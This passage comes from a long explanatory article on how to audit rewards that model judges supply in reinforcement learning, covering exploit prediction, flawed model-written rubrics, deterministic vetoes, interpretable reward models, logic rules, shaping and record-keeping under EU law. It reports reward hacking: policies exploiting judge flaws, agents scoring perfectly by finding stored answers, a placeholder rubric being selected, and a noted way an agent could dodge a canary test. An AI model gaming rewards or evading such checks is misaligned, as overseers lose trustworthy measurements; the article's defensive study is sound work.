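| A | 0.2% | 90% | 0.46 |
| B | 3% | 40% | 3.07 |
| C | 5% | 2% | 0.26 |

B earns rewards almost seven times as often as A. If a pattern needs about 400 rewards to take hold, B would take hold in 130 steps at its starting rate, while A would need 870. An inspector who tested only the judge would worry most about A, and one who looked only at the policy would worry most about C. Both would underrate B because the danger depends on the policy as well as the judge, as it did with the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

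The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges. The policy's only reward was the judge's verdict, and a hidden rule-based checker measured outcomes independently. In 12 runs, the policy exploited a flaw. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In five, that pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most nor the one the policy produced most.

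In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave opposite predictions. Exposure was right every time. They also repeated four earlier runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of them, and the judge's acceptance rate in none. Blocking the pattern that had dominated a main run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy found another.

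A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a version of another that its developers had trained further to check answers. The trained version had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's normal answers, and the original had 0.933. But policies exploited the trained version in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one. The trained version accepted one kind of empty answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Such answers are too rare in normal output to affect an accuracy score much.

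All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO helps to explain this. In a group of eight attempts where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted attempt has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts only the exploit, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six of the eight attempts, the advantage is about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more when honest attempts usually fail.

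The experiment was limited to a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which almost never produced the flawed patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 answers). Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs. Without this seeding, the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. The audit covers only 14 known patterns and predicts only which one the policy will exploit first. In several runs, a different pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later took over.

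Newer judges also seem harder to fool with these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only one of the 14, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted each on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Rubrics that models write

Experts can't write a rubric for every training task, so models increasingly write the rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these model-written rubrics reward honest answers when the evidence doesn't support the answer the question demands.

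One task is to give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The supplied documents mention no prevention trials and contain no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain why the evidence can't provide one. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with seven criteria, one of which gives full marks for stating a probability of 0.0% because no trials exist. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36. Anyone who reads that criterion closely can see the error, because a lack of trials doesn't mean that a drug has no effect, but someone has to read it before training starts.

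To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave each rubric to another model and asked it to write the highest-scoring answer it could. A judge then scored that answer against an honest one. A rubric failed if the model's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and violated the task's list of permitted and forbidden claims. Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8–26% of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the failure rates were 36–98%.

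When Qin and colleagues wrote rubrics directly from the lists of permitted and forbidden claims, none of the 45 failed. This suggests that better rubrics are possible, but the test favours them because the model that checked for violations used the same lists.

Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. Failure rates on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correction for testing three models. Whether a rubric fails also depends partly on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that didn't, so an inspector who approves one rubric learns little about the next.

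The measured failure rates depend on another model's judgement. For the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked for violations, 67% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did and 76% when GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Generated rubrics did better when the answers weren't written to exploit them. In a small test on 18 hard tasks, a model that hadn't seen the rubric wrote five answers to each task, and the judge used a generated rubric to pick the best. It picked an honest answer in all 13 tasks that had at least one. Qin and colleagues did not test training, which puts much more optimization pressure on a rubric than choosing among five answers does.

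### Checks that a judge can't overrule

A program can check some of the criteria in a rubric without a model. In the crash example, it can run the software to see whether it still crashes, run the new test on the old code, where the test should fail, and compare the changed files with a permitted list. Only the explanation of the cause, worth 2 of the 14 points, needs a model's judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise uses deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same input, where possible, and shows the model judge only the evidence needed for the remaining criteria.

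*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge may credit an agent's fluent account of a task that failed. It proposes revising the judge's rubric using attempts whose true outcomes are known, then testing it on different tasks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) makes the broadest case for deterministic checks, based on several months of experience with self-improving agents. In these systems, a model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions, and the software keeps the version that scores best. The agents mostly reviewed contracts and compliance documents, and one system graded code. Wahi lists 11 ways the scores went wrong.

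In one case, the rewriting model replaced a code judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unusable, and the surrounding software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real grades, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software selected the placeholder. In another case, agents scored 47 out of 47 after finding files of stored answers, but only 32 without access to them.

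Rewriting the rubric didn't reliably improve the judge. The code judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of changes to its instructions, then rose to 51.9% when Wahi made it write its reasons before its score. He concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than advising it. The evidence is thin, since the percentages correspond to 25, 23 and 28 of 54 code repositories, measured once each. In addition, a model produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

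His proposed system lets a model judge advise, while deterministic checks can veto its approval. It accepts a change only if

1. the change passes fixed checks, such as a limit on its size and a test that the output format still works;
2. a model judge approves it;
3. the agent's pass rate doesn't fall when the software runs the evaluation again.

In about 50 rounds of rewriting, Wahi counted 13 times that the automatic checks rejected or reversed a change. In six of these, the model judge had approved a change that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are the strongest evidence against giving the judge the final decision. The total of 13 is less certain because it includes the empty rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught.

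Deterministic checks have faults too. The default score of 3 came from ordinary code. So did a bug that reversed some of the correct labels and led the system to delete valid tax rules from an agent's instructions. An inspector can at least find and fix such errors by reading the code. A fixed check also catches only what its author anticipated. Two of the 13 rejections happened because the rewriting model had received looser limits than the check enforced. In two of the ten sets of test cases, a model judge decides whether each case passes, so the pass rates for those sets aren't deterministic, although the comparison between them is.

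One of Wahi's checks doesn't require knowing how an agent might cheat. He adds a test case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. He got the idea from a faulty test case that exposed the agents using stored answers. An agent that deliberately failed the impossible case would escape detection, though he hasn't seen this happen.

Engineers can test the reward in a similar way before any agent trains on it. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples and re-runs all the earlier cases after each repair to check that the repair hasn't broken anything. It keeps the reward fixed during use, so every score from that period comes from the same version.

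## Putting named features and rules back around a judge

A program can check whether a software agent has fixed a crash, which leaves less for a model judge to decide. Researchers have tried to divide the work of other judges in a similar way, so that people can read at least part of the objective. The table compares six designs.

| Design | Audit questions it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
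| Score named concepts, then add them up | What caused a score, what a new weight would change | A label for every concept; perhaps accuracy |
| Find features inside the network, then name them | The same two, once someone has checked the names | Naming and checking thousands of features |
| Learn unnamed features from users' choices | What a new weight would change, but only in numbers | Data from users |
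| Let users edit a list of coded features | All six, down to the measurements | Demonstrations, and a measurement for each feature |
| Put a hard rule beside the judge | All six for the rule, none for the judge | A sensor; lost reward for good attempts that break the rule |
| Let the judge give only hints | What is rewarded, if the success reward is readable | A separate success reward; slower learning if the hints are bad |

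### Concepts with names

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model for chatbots that scores ten named concepts before it gives a reward. The concepts include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck, because everything about an answer has to pass through the concept scores to affect the reward. For a prompt x and an answer y,

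reward = w1(x)·c1(x, y) + … + w10(x)·c10(x, y)

One network predicts the concept scores c. Another sets the weights w from the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem.

A similar model for our cup robot might give these invented scores:

| Concept | Weight | Score, attempt A | Score, attempt B | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
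| Gentle | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Nothing spilled | 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | +2.7 |
| Reward | | 7.8 | 5.6 | +2.2 |

This restores the breakdown that a preference judge lacks. An inspector can also calculate that B would win if the weight for gentleness were above 5.4. But that result holds for only one instruction, since another may produce different weights. And nobody can work out the concept scores of an untried attempt without a recording to run through the network.

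GPT-4o supplied the training labels by comparing pairs of answers on each concept, so every fully labelled pair needed ten concept labels as well as an overall preference. Laguna and colleagues reduced this work by requesting the most informative labels first. Concept accuracy then rose faster than with randomly chosen labels, while preference accuracy stayed about the same.

The experiment can't show whether the bottleneck lowers accuracy. The researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten concept ratings, so those ten concepts were bound to be enough to predict them. Real preferences may depend on something outside those ten.

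### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a network scores a gentle attempt 0.9 for "gentle" if the cup ends up on the shelf, and 0.7 if it ends up on the floor. Both scores count as "gentle", so the concept accuracy is perfect. But the 0.2 difference also passes the cup's location to the final step, so an inspector who raised the weight for gentleness would unknowingly raise the reward for placement too.

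This is called leakage, and accuracy figures may not show it at all. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models that both predicted their concepts and the final label with about 99% accuracy. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as a final step trained on true concepts, but the other's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower because it had relied on extra information in the scores. In another pair, both models predicted the concepts perfectly, and the gap was 67 points.

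A large drop in this test proves that a model leaks, but a model can pass and still leak. Parisini and colleagues therefore measure leakage directly for each concept:

leakage = max(0, (I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)) / H(label))

H is the uncertainty about the final label, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true values of "gentle" remove 10% of the uncertainty about which attempt people prefer, and the predicted scores remove 25%, the leakage is 0.15.

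Even a leakage score near zero needs checking. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores would therefore appear to explain its predictions when they did not. A model with probabilistic concepts leaked most in that comparison, which covered a single training run. Laguna and colleagues' reward model also uses probabilistic concept scores, so it would be worth testing for leakage.

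Another test shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the examples, so if the model still predicts well, it must be getting that information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied tests of this kind and found that one existing type of model leaked strongly through its continuous concept scores.

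The most direct repair is to round every concept to yes or no and train the final step separately on the concepts' true values. According to Parisini and colleagues, a model built this way can't leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that binary concepts can still leak, though less, so rounding alone may not be enough.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting a model to its named concepts can substantially reduce its accuracy. If our list has no concept for an upside-down cup, a leaking model might still penalise one by lowering its score for "cup on shelf". A strict model would give it the full score, just as the original formula did. Leakage can therefore make a reward more accurate while making its breakdown more misleading.

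### Features found first and named afterwards

A network's internal activations contain a lot of information about its input, but individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites them as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM on top of such a list:

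reward = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + …

Here z is how strongly a feature is active, and w is a fixed weight learned from ordinary preference comparisons. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for each answer. Each score is therefore an exact sum of at most 192 terms, which is still a long list.

Nobody chose these features in advance. After training, GPT-4o received text that had activated each feature and wrote a description, which is only a guess about what the feature responds to. For example, one feature with a positive weight is named "ethical considerations", but its printed examples include an ordinary offer to answer further questions. An inspector who relied on the name might miss that the model could be rewarding polite endings.

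Editing a feature's weight works better than editing a prompt. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant and rescored a benchmark. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and barely changed for everything else. This is partly because changing a weight can't affect the score of an answer for which that feature is zero. The test measured only scores, not what a policy would learn from the edited reward.

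SARM needs no concept labels and shows no clear loss of accuracy. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter model drops the later layers, which leaves about 4.3 billion parameters. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models for text, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for the best 7.5-billion-parameter reward model tested. Versions built on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the comparison included no conventional reward model that small.

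Features can still mislead when researchers select them using reward. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the answer looked complete, not by the quality of the reasoning.

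All of this evidence comes from text. The closest robot studies look inside policies, not reward models. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), for example, looks for features linked to success and failure in 500 recorded attempts.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also test whether the feature names are right. They choose each name from a fixed list and keep it only if its precision and recall on new attempts both pass a minimum. Suppose a feature called "bowl grasped" is active in 200 frames of new video, and the robot is holding the bowl in 190 of them. The name's precision is 95%. If the robot holds the bowl in 1,000 frames altogether, the name's recall is only 19%.

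For features that represent decisions, the researchers also force the feature on and watch the robot. In one policy, forcing 12 of 14 motion features on made the arm move in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. These methods matter because names often fail to generalise. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Swann and colleagues, who classed at most one in ten features of robot policies as general. An inspector could apply the same naming test to a robot reward model, using videos in which the drawer's position is known.

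### Learning which features people care about

Users can also show which features matter without naming them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that was helping them find lost items. They chose from 5,192 videos for its screen, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. Each person tried about 73 options on the robot and ignored many others.

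Their method, CLEA, trains a network to turn each option into a list of numbers. It takes two options that a person tried and one that the same person ignored, or the other way round, and minimises

max(0, distance within the pair − distance to the third option + margin)

This moves options closer together if a person treated them alike. For a new user, the reward is then a weighted sum of the resulting features, and only the weights have to be learned.

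The researchers tested the features on rankings by 42 other people. One of the two main measures, completeness, was how well a neural network could predict a person's choices from the features. CLEA combined with a standard autoencoder did best for videos and sounds. For head movements, a random, untrained network tied for first, so CLEA's training added nothing measurable there.

Simplicity measures how closely and quickly the weights of a linear reward align with a person's preference over the course of 100 comparisons. Features trained with CLEA, usually combined with another method, scored highest in 13 of 15 tests, but the top score was only 0.44, where 1 means perfect alignment throughout. The completeness test used a neural network as the reward, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a linear reward would lose.

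An inspector can read every weight in such a reward, but a weight of 0.8 on feature 5 means little if nobody knows what feature 5 is. Dennler and colleagues suggest explaining a user's favourite signal by showing the most similar signal from the earlier group. This helps people recognise what a region of the feature space contains, but it doesn't give them a term they can dispute.

A more readable method for robots is FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). Its reward is a weighted sum of named features, each written as code. If a user tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill any on a laptop, GPT-4o can make three kinds of edit:

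1. Add the distance to the laptop as a feature.
2. Widen that feature to cover all electronic devices.
3. Remove a feature that no longer matters, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then set the weights. The finished reward is again an explicit formula, and an inspector can compare the lists before and after each correction. On seven small navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1. Twelve people who corrected a simulated robot arm rated FLEX better than both alternatives at understanding what they meant.

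The program works only if it has the position and properties of every relevant object. FLEX also uses corrections only to choose features, so if a user asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX does not increase the weight on that feature. And because a language model decides which features to delete as irrelevant, someone should check the deletions as carefully as the additions.

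### Rules that a high score can't offset

In a weighted sum, good results can make up for dangerous ones. A hard rule prevents this. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such rules about measurements over time, with words like "always" and "eventually". Each rule has a margin, which is positive when the robot obeys it and negative when it doesn't. For the rule "force always below 50 newtons",

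margin = minimum over time of (50 − force)

If the limit is 50 newtons and the force peaks at 42, the margin is 8. If the force stays at 20 newtons except for one moment at 57, the margin is −7. The simulated care robot that pressed with 3,000 newtons would have a margin of −2,950, however well it scratched for the rest of the episode.

"Eventually" uses the maximum instead. For "the cup comes within 2 cm of its target in the first 20 seconds", the margin is the largest value of (2 − distance) during that time. If the cup gets no closer than 0.5 cm, the margin is 1.5 cm. To require both rules, we divide each margin by its limit, which puts newtons and centimetres on a common scale, and take the smaller result. This gives 8/50 = 0.16 for force and 1.5/2 = 0.75 for distance, so the combined margin is 0.16.

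A designer can then use the judge's score as the reward when the margin is positive, and give 0 otherwise. An inspector can prove from this formula that every attempt with a recorded force of 50 newtons or more gets 0, whatever the judge's score. Below 50 newtons, the reward still depends entirely on the judge's score, even at 49 newtons.

This proof covers only the reward, so the trained robot might still press too hard in a new situation. A monitor that runs while the robot works gives more protection. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) writes a robot's instructions as temporal-logic rules, monitors them during the task and uses the results to replan. It succeeded 54–89% of the time in five of six altered versions of a robot benchmark. The monitor enforces only the written rules, so someone still has to check that they match the instructions.

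The guarantee also depends on accurate measurement. If a sensor reads 20% low, a recorded peak of 42 newtons is really 52.5, and the robot has broken the 50-newton limit while appearing to stay 8 newtons under it. A sensor that takes ten readings a second can miss an impact that lasts less than a tenth of a second. If the rule is "the cup is always upright" and a vision-language model decides whether it is upright, the inspector again has to test a model's judgement.

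Rules can be too strict as well, like the 1 mm limit on moving other objects in the wrong-drawer experiments.

### Using the judge only for hints

The published driving rewards often mixed hints with the goal, so a car could score well by following the hints. Potential-based shaping, which the EPIC distance ignores, prevents this by setting the hint at each step to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the potential Φ estimates how promising a state is.

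When we add up the discounted hints over an attempt, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

γ^T·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of steps. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(first state) is left. The robot can't change its starting state, so the hints shift the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

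In this example, a drawer has a potential of 0.2 when closed and 0.5 when half open, and γ is 1. A robot that half-opens the drawer, closes it and half-opens it again gets hints of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, then −0.5 when time runs out, for a total of −0.2. Holding the drawer half open for 90 steps adds nothing, whereas it earned 45 points when we used the same scores directly as a reward. A robot that fully opens the drawer, which ends the attempt, also gets −0.2 in hints, plus 1 for success.

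*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a model judge to supply the potential. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images, and a network learns scores from its answers, much as in RL-VLM-F. The potential is the network's score, mapped to the range 0 to 0.9. Because the potential stays below the success reward of 1, the final step into a successful state still earns some reward.

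The judge was inaccurate. Depending on the task, 48% to 75% of its labels were correct, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four tasks, the judge chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. The hints still sped up learning on all five main tasks, compared with the success reward alone. Adding the network's scores directly to the success reward interfered with learning on three of those tasks.

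The hints helped slightly on two further tasks where the labels were no better than chance. The researchers also replaced the judge with a program whose error rate they controlled. Robots eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, although mostly wrong labels slowed early learning. All the experiments were in simulation.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, and only if the success reward is right. In these tests, the simulator reported whether the object had reached its goal. If Robometer had supplied the success reward in the drawer task, shaping would have preserved its failure to distinguish the two drawers. Shaping also can't make gentle handling part of the objective if the success reward leaves it out. And it doesn't ensure that training finds the best policy, since bad hints can lead a robot away from it for a long time.

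An inspector also has to check the implementation. Müller and Kudenko define the potential as 0 at the end of an attempt, but their printed algorithm uses the network's raw score as the potential and shows neither the squeezing nor the change to 0. If the code left out the change to 0, our robot would gain 0.3 by finishing with the drawer half open instead of closed, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

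Small changes to the formula can also remove the guarantee. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge how far a text-based agent has progressed through a list of milestones. It discounts later hints more steeply than the cancellation requires, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. With γ = 1 and the extra discount set to 0.5, the next state's potential counts for a half, the one after that for a quarter, and so on. An agent can therefore gain by reaching a highly rated state early and staying there.

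Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't preserve the best policy. Training with it raised success rates by 3–8 percentage points over training on outcomes alone, in all six combinations of agent and environment. But the progress judgements are part of the objective, so an inspector has to test whether they contain exploitable errors as well as whether they speed up learning.

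## Records that let an outsider reconstruct the objective

Most of the checks so far assume that the inspector has the reward. An outsider, such as a regulator or an accident investigator, has only the records that the developer kept. These are often incomplete even for explicit rewards. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one described its objective in full.

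### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Reward Report, a standard six-section document that describes what a system optimises and why. Developers already had model cards, which describe a trained model and its test results, and datasheets, which describe training data.

| Section | Examples of what the developer writes down |
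|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates when this reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal in words, the metrics in the reward, other metrics kept for oversight, known reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the team built the reward, scaled its terms and measured each one |
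| Evaluation | Tests before deployment, and how far their results apply to real use |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, which events should trigger a revision, and a log of changes |

Several of these questions would help an inspector find faults like those described in earlier sections. A developer who explains how the team scaled the terms has to disclose the trial and error involved. The developer also lists metrics that matter for oversight but aren't in the reward, and explains why each was left out. For the robot that scratched itches, that list might well have included peak force.

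An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), described Reward Reports as documentation to write before a system is deployed. In Gilbert and colleagues' version, developers keep revising the reports, and they call the change log the key difference from other kinds of documentation. Developers could revise a report on a fixed schedule, when a safety metric crosses a threshold, or when a group with the right to request an audit demands it.

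Their reason is that a system's effects can change after deployment in ways nobody could have written down beforehand. Developers may retrain the policy on new data, and people may change their behaviour because of the system. For example, café staff might start filling glasses closer to the brim because the robot seems steady, which makes spills more likely even though the robot and its reward haven't changed.

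Gilbert and colleagues' main worked example is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. The report, which they prepared with help from the chatbot's designers, raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public use. Three more reports cover a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. None of the four is about a robot that handles objects.

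*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) later used Reward Reports as an example of documentation that continues after deployment. But the reports are voluntary, and a developer can answer their questions honestly without giving an outsider enough information to reconstruct the objective. For example, a developer could truthfully write that "a vision-language model grades each attempt from 1 to 5", but nobody could calculate a score from that description.

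### What to store when a model gives the reward

The cup formula fits on one page, along with its discount factor, the length of a time step, the conditions that end an attempt and a description of each measurement. Anyone with that page and the recorded measurements could recalculate the scores decades later. The developer would also have to keep the classifier that decides whether the cup is on the shelf, because it isn't a formula.

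A model judge needs a longer record.

| Record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and its weights if the developer has them | Another version may give different verdicts |
| Full prompt and rubric, with every revision | Rewording alone can change a verdict from failure to success |
| Camera views, frame times and any editing of the pictures | A judge can't respond to events that its pictures leave out |
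| Decoding settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words | The same video may get a different grade on another run |
| The judge's raw output for every attempt | A default value can hide a failure, as when Wahi's software recorded unusable output as 3 out of 5 |
| The code that turns outputs into rewards | Penalties per step and cut-off scores are part of the objective |
| Test results by type of failure, including known false positives | A good overall figure can hide one serious error, such as opening the wrong drawer |
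| Calibration results | If the judge gives a 90% chance of success, about 90% of such attempts should succeed |

RRM-Hub, the toolbox for testing reward models, already keeps raw outputs and code versions. The pictures take up more space. A training run in the drawer experiment had 5,040 attempts, and Robometer scored eight pictures from each. At 100 kilobytes each, those 40,320 pictures would need about 4 gigabytes. The weights of a judge with 4 billion parameters need about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A developer who runs the judge on its own computers could therefore store everything in the table on an ordinary memory stick.

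In some methods, such as RL-VLM-F, the reward network keeps changing while the policy trains. If the developer archives only the final network, an outsider can't tell what objective the robot was pursuing when it picked up a bad habit. The developer needs to save the network at intervals, together with the labels used to train it.

### Judges that only their owners can run

Many of the strongest models are hosted, so customers query them over the internet and never receive the weights. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the model behind an interface can change while the interface stays the same. The owner can also withdraw the model.

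The developer's stored grades would remain, but nobody could use the original judge to score an untried behaviour, find out what caused a grade by altering the video, try a new prompt, or check whether an answer repeats. These are four of the six audit questions. For the cup formula, an auditor can answer the same four using only the written formula and some arithmetic.

A developer can at least detect a change by keeping a fixed set of videos and scoring them again every week. If a change alters a share s of verdicts, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen videos gets a new verdict is

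1 − (1 − s)^n

If a change to the judge alters 2% of its verdicts, comparing its verdicts before and after the change has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference with 50 videos and a 98% chance with 200. This assumes that an unchanged judge always gives the same verdict on the same video. If it doesn't, the developer first has to measure how often the verdicts differ by chance.

This reveals that the judge has changed but doesn't restore the old one. Using a judge whose weights the developer can keep is more reliable, but it may reduce accuracy, since a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best judges in several of the earlier tests. The developer could also train a reward network on the hosted judge's verdicts and train the policy only on the network's scores. The developer can then archive the exact reward that trained the robot, although nobody could query the original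 judge to explain or correct its labels.

### A spilled drink

In an invented incident, a café robot tips the glass of hot tea it is carrying and scalds a customer. The robot learned from a model judge whose rubric gave 5 for delivering the drink without a spill, 2 for delivering it with a spill, and 1 for not delivering it. Investigators want to know whether the reward was badly designed, the judge failed to see spills, or the policy spilled the tea despite correct grades.

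During training, the developer weighed every glass before and after each attempt. The reward didn't use these measurements, so they are an independent record of what happened. The investigators use them to sort the first 1,000 attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts | Average grade | Grade under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, no spill | 300 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Delivered, some spilled | 200 | 4.6 | 2 |
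| Not delivered | 500 | 1.1 | 1 |

The average grade for all attempts was 2.91. Deliveries with spills scored well above that, so weak optimisation would have made them more common, like the wrong-object failures in the drawer experiment. If the judge had followed the rubric exactly, deliveries with spills would have scored 2, below an overall average of 2.4, and optimisation would have made them less common. The written objective was therefore adequate in this respect, but the grades didn't match it.

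The investigators next look at the pictures the judge received from 50 of the attempts with spills. In 38 of them, the glass or the robot's arm hides the liquid, so the judge had no direct evidence of a spill. A second camera might have prevented these errors. The liquid is visible in the other 12, but most of those attempts also got a 5.

To find out why, the investigators erase the liquid from the 12 sets of pictures and run the original judge on both versions. If the grades stay the same, the judge was probably not responding to the liquid. If an attempt gets a 4 with the liquid and a 5 without it, the spill lowered the grade, but by less than the rubric requires. The developer would fix the first problem with a better judge or clearer pictures, and could try to fix the second with a stricter prompt. The investigators can run this test only if the original judge still exists.

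Other records would have pointed to a different cause.

| What the records show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The rubric gives a 4 for a delivery with a spill, and the judge follows it | Reward |
| The rubric penalises spills, but attempts with spills got high grades | Judge, or the pictures it received |
| Attempts with spills got low grades and became rare, but the robot spilled a taller glass than any it had trained with | Policy |

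With the first rubric, the overall average would be 2.8, so a score of 4 would still make spills more common. To support the third finding, the investigators need the version of the policy that was on the robot, the spill rate throughout training, and a recording of the accident. They should also rerun that policy with tall and short glasses. If it spills only the tall ones, that supports the explanation, though they would still have to rule out a worn gripper or a wet floor.

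The causes can also overlap, because a judge that misses spills may have trained a policy that is especially bad with tall glasses. If the developer had saved only a graph of average reward, the investigators couldn't tell any of these explanations apart.

### What European law requires

The main safety law for robots sold in Europe will soon be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and has several requirements for records:

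- A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software.
- The log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years from each upload.
- For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and that data must last a year.
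- For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it.

None of these provisions mentions reward functions. The first three concern software that runs on the machine. A trained robot doesn't need its reward to operate, so a model judge usually stays on the developer's computers or with the company that hosts it. A manufacturer could keep a complete log of the robot's software without recording which judge trained it. The requirement to describe development is more promising, but a general description is enough to meet it.

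The logs of versions and decisions also cover only safety software. That clearly includes software that stops the robot's arm when a person comes close, but it may not include a policy for carrying tea. The regulation excludes some machines, including research machines for temporary laboratory use and many household appliances, so some home robots may not be covered.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the rules on software changes and version logs because the technical standards weren't ready. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not postpone these rules.

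The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of the objective. The technical documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes "what the system is designed to optimise for". The developer must also describe any use of pre-trained systems from other companies and keep signed and dated test reports. The list doesn't name reward functions either, but a developer who answers honestly should at least disclose that a model judge supplied the reward. It's less clear that the developer would have to include the prompt, the raw grades or a working copy of the judge.

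The Act's *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't mention rewards or training objectives. Better system logs may not be enough, because people's decisions also contribute to failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and model versions miss failures in how people delegate and oversee work. In the café case, the missing information might include who approved the judge after seeing its test results.

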